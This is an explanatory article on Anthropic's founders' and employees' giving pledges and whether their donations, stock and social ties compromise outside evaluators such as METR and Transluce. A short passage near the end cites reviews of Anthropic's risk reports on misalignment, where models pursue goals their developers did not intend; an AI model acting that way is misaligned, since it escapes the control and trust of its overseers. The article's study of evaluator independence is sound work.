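Billionaires have a poor record of keeping promises to give away their wealth. The Giving Pledge is a public, non-binding promise by very rich people to give away at least half of their wealth, in life or at death. A 2025 review by the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank, found that only 8 of the 22 American signatories who had died had met the pledge. That sample is small and made up mostly of older people, but the Anthropic founders' pledge is larger, at 80%, and just as unenforceable.

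One skeptic in the EA movement has offered an even-money bet that Dario Amodei will donate less than $1 billion before June 2027, noting that Anthropic's founders have distanced themselves from EA and rarely discuss their giving. But Amodei has publicly signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, a promise to donate at least 10% of one's income, and was giving to GiveWell as a graduate student.

The bet is a poor test of the founders' sincerity. Their lock-up covers gifts and may last until November 2027, so the skeptic could win even if Amodei intends to give everything away. Still, the founders could have donated some of their stock before the listing, and there is no public sign that they donated much.

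The same skeptic expects many employees to give substantial amounts. Employees can claim a match, and some of their stock is already in DAFs, where they can't take it back. But the stock already in DAFs may be only a small part of the total, since Anthropic had recorded little of the match's estimated cost by the end of March 2026. Some employees have surely given more since then, but the lock-up now prevents most of the remaining donations until spring.

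David Callahan, who edits the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that the very rich often give little at first because they are busy and have too many options. He still expects Anthropic's donors to follow through eventually. For AI safety groups, a long delay could be nearly as bad as a broken promise, since many believe the next few years are the most important for their work.

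## Whether the money compromises independent scrutiny of Anthropic

If the money arrives, some of it may go to groups that check whether Anthropic's models are safe. One such group, the non-profit Transluce, already got 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and another 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*.

Anthropic's employees may prefer to fund groups that don't threaten its share price, since a higher price gives them more to donate. Charities and funds that hold the stock, or hope to receive some, may avoid criticizing the company. Evaluators may also judge Anthropic leniently because they share friends, former colleagues and beliefs with its staff, and this could happen even without any donations.

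If donors are biased, critics of Anthropic should get less money than equally good groups that don't criticize it. If funds that hold the stock are biased, they should treat those critics worse than other funds do. If evaluators are biased, they should judge Anthropic more leniently than its rivals when the evidence is similar. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of these predictions. The evidence so far consists of donation policies, a few funding figures, statements by individuals and the evaluators' own reports.

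### Who accepts the money

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages severe risks from its models. Transformer reported that the February 2026 version requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on that version, noted on the forum LessWrong that many employees have social ties to the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for potential reviewers. Karnofsky himself co-founded GiveWell and what is now Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

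Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) restates the company's standard that evaluators shouldn't hold its equity or depend on it financially. It is unclear whether gifts from employees count as financial dependence. Under the old match terms, Anthropic supplies three-quarters of a fully matched gift. An evaluator could therefore refuse corporate money, accept a grant from an employee's DAF, and still receive mostly stock contributed by the company. Transluce received nothing directly from AI developers in 2025, but its figures don't show how much of the 32%, if any, came from the match.

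METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers can control them, has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on the EA Forum that METR was open to gifts from lab employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. By March 2026, METR refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions. It told Transformer that it was usually stricter in practice. By November, METR had ruled out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", which also covers grants that employees recommend from their donor-advised funds.

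Other groups that might receive the money have chosen differently. They include Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI; the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, which work on reducing its risks; and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI and publishes Transformer.

| Organization | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees | Policy as of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR | Refuses cash, uses free model access | Refuses | November 2026 |
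| Transluce | May accept, with disclosure | Accepts, with disclosure | November 2026 |
| Epoch AI | Accepts | Not reported | March 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | Not reported | No published policy | March 2026 |
| Tarbell Center | Refuses | Refuses | March 2026 |

The March entries come from Transformer and may be out of date, given how quickly METR's policy changed.

Even the strict policies have gaps. Transluce counts someone as a developer's employee only if they worked there when they gave the money, so its 32% figure leaves out former employees who still own Anthropic stock. METR's published policy doesn't mention former employees. METR also takes money from the Astralis Foundation and from pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Transformer expects both to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving, and some of that money could reach METR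 unless someone screens it out.

Some evaluators also have more direct financial ties to Anthropic. METR uses free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the tokens are worth millions of dollars and that an evaluator that accepts them isn't financially independent. Testing a model requires running it, so some free access seems reasonable. But METR also uses the tokens for general research and engineering, which is closer to a subsidy.

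Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has a more obvious financial reason to please Anthropic than a charity does when it gets occasional gifts from Anthropic's staff.

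### Donors who own the stock

One Anthropic employee, who has made a legally binding pledge to donate half their equity, has argued publicly that owning stock barely affects their judgment. The employee reasoned that their colleagues together hold far more stock and care about many of the same causes, so even without any equity, the employee would have about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed. They also said that they hadn't noticed the stock influencing them when they argued internally for things that would cost Anthropic money, and that their friends and workplace probably distorted their views much more.

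The numbers support the first part of this argument. Suppose an early employee pledges half of a $1 million grant, so charities are due $2 million, including the match, and she keeps $500,000. If the share price falls by 10%, she loses $50,000 and her charities lose $200,000. But the same fall would cut the value of all matched pledges, about $66 billion at the listing price, by $6.6 billion. If her colleagues fund the causes she cares about, her own stock adds almost nothing to what those causes would lose.

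This is a good argument against expecting much from one employee giving up their equity. But it assumes that all of Anthropic's staff share the same incentive, so it does little to show that they are unbiased as a whole. Someone replied that not consciously thinking about money is weak evidence that money has no effect. The employee accepted that outsiders could reasonably worry about this, and said they were biased in many other ways.

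There is less evidence about where the donations go. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI. Transformer reported that she has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". If she is right, the bias lies mainly with an established funder and its donors, and it began before most employees could give much.

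Coefficient could have other reasons for turning her down. Its main foundation faces tight limits on lobbying, and its grantmakers may think a pause campaign is a bad idea. By early 2025, the foundation had stopped funding work on whether AI systems could be conscious, as well as many Republican-leaning think tanks, and neither decision had an obvious connection to Anthropic's share price. Elmore's case would be much stronger if funders with no AI stock consistently rated her group above the ones Coefficient supports.

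Others on the EA Forum worry about who funds oversight of AI companies. EA persuaded people to work on AI safety, some of them got rich at AI companies, and they now fund the groups that watch those companies. One writer made two predictions that could test this worry: within five years, money from Anthropic stock would make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that had called for binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest of the field.

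The 40% threshold could be easy to reach, at least in technical research, where all donors gave roughly $300 million at most in 2025. If Anthropic's staff added $200 million a year, they would supply 40% of the new total. That $200 million is only about 6% of what they would give each year if they paid out 5% of the matched pledges. Reaching the threshold wouldn't show bias, because the money could all go to excellent, independent groups. Slower growth among Anthropic's critics would be better evidence of bias, though it could also reflect donors' honest doubts about binding limits.

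A commenter quoted by Transformer argued that even if nobody is biased, critics could easily portray groups that take this money as "something like a lobbying arm of Anthropic equity holders". *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some evaluators already face attacks over their ties to effective altruism. METR has refused employees' gifts, but Bass (2026) still claimed in a post on X that it was "on Anthropic's payroll" because its funders depended on Anthropic stock.

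### Funds that hold the stock

Bass's charge is about the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a non-profit in 2025. Bass alleged that the stake is in the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and makes up most of its portfolio. The couple no longer profit personally when the shares rise, but the non-profit can give away more, and if it funds AI safety, the groups that depend on it gain too.

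Even if Bass is right about where the stock is, METR does not depend entirely on Good Ventures. Its listed funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute, but not Good Ventures or Coefficient. Gyges argued that Coefficient's money still reaches METR, pointing to $10 million that METR received from a Coefficient-funded program at the research organization RAND. Gyges suspected that the people involved had always intended the money for METR, but acknowledged having no proof.

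A non-profit that hopes to receive Anthropic stock may also hold back its criticism, and this would be harder to detect. Its director could drop a critical report a few months before the lock-up ends without anyone threatening the charity. The best evidence would be softened drafts, or staff explaining why they softened them. No such case appears to be public, but this is only mildly reassuring because people rarely disclose that they censored themselves.

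### Evaluators with friends at the company

Anthropic's evaluators have close personal ties to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges quoted the first disclosure and argued that accountants with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit.

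Evaluators may also want jobs at the companies they assess. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives the example of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still answered "No" to a standard checklist question about whether evaluation staff also worked for the company, because the question covers only current employment. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

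To its credit, METR disclosed enough for outsiders to spot the problem. But the job talks are more worrying than most gifts to METR would be, because a job at Anthropic could bring the evaluator a large equity grant, while a donation goes to the organization. The test in METR's own policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment", and many people probably would in this case.

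The main evidence on the other side is METR's record of criticizing Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 risk report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that this risk was very low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) called the August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", in which Anthropic's models pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR published that review on October 20, a month before the listing. Anthropic could have vetoed it or redacted parts of it, but did neither.

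In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

So METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic at a bad time for the company. This doesn't rule out bias, because in both autumn reviews METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low. METR may well have been right, but a skeptic would look for leniency in that judgment. One way to check would be to compare how METR treats different companies, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes this easier because it assesses Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together.

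METR now refuses donations from Anthropic staff, so its reviews are also a poor test of whether such donations affect evaluators. Transluce's evaluations of Anthropic's models would be a better test.

Anthropic also controls what evaluators can see and publish, whoever funds them. For METR's October assessment, it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that the redactions mattered. Gyges argued that METR's staff know Anthropic can end their access.

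### What could be done about it

DAFs could sell donated Anthropic stock as soon as the lock-up allows. Once a fund holds cash or a broad mix of investments, its grants no longer shrink when Anthropic's share price falls. Selling also protects charities against a crash, so it makes sense even for donors who don't worry about bias. However, the fund would miss any further rise in the share price, and charities could still hope for future gifts from employees who own a lot of stock.

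Donors could instead give to pooled funds in which independent grantmakers choose the recipients. An evaluator would then have less reason to worry about annoying a particular donor, especially if the fund committed several years of funding in advance. But the fund's managers would still want their donors to give again. The field also has few experienced grantmakers, and many of them know people at Anthropic.

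Evaluators could follow METR and refuse the money. This works best for groups that judge Anthropic directly, since they lose the most if the public stops trusting them. But refusing leaves them less money for hiring. Barnes wrote that hiring was METR's main constraint, and that it had to compete for researchers with AI companies whose pay was soaring. If evaluators that accept employees' money can pay more, the ones that refuse it may lose staff to them.

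If Anthropic's employees fund most alignment research, foundations that now support that research could give more to evaluators such as METR. METR could then grow without taking gifts from Anthropic staff, although its budget would still depend indirectly on the company's success.

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and any group can adopt it immediately. In its article on Anthropic's donors, Transformer disclosed its funding from Coefficient and a donation to its publisher from Kaufman, whom it interviewed. A few days later, it added that Longview had donated too. Readers can consider these ties when judging its reporting, including the donation policies in the table above.

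The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations, wrote the standard behind METR's checklist. Bak-Coleman criticized the standard for letting evaluators' donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He had argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) that moving those stakes to charities wouldn't settle the matter, because the public also has to believe that evaluators are independent. Transluce's 32% figure is more useful than a general statement that a group manages its conflicts of interest. It would be more useful still if Transluce separated employees' own stock from Anthropic's match and counted former employees who still hold shares.
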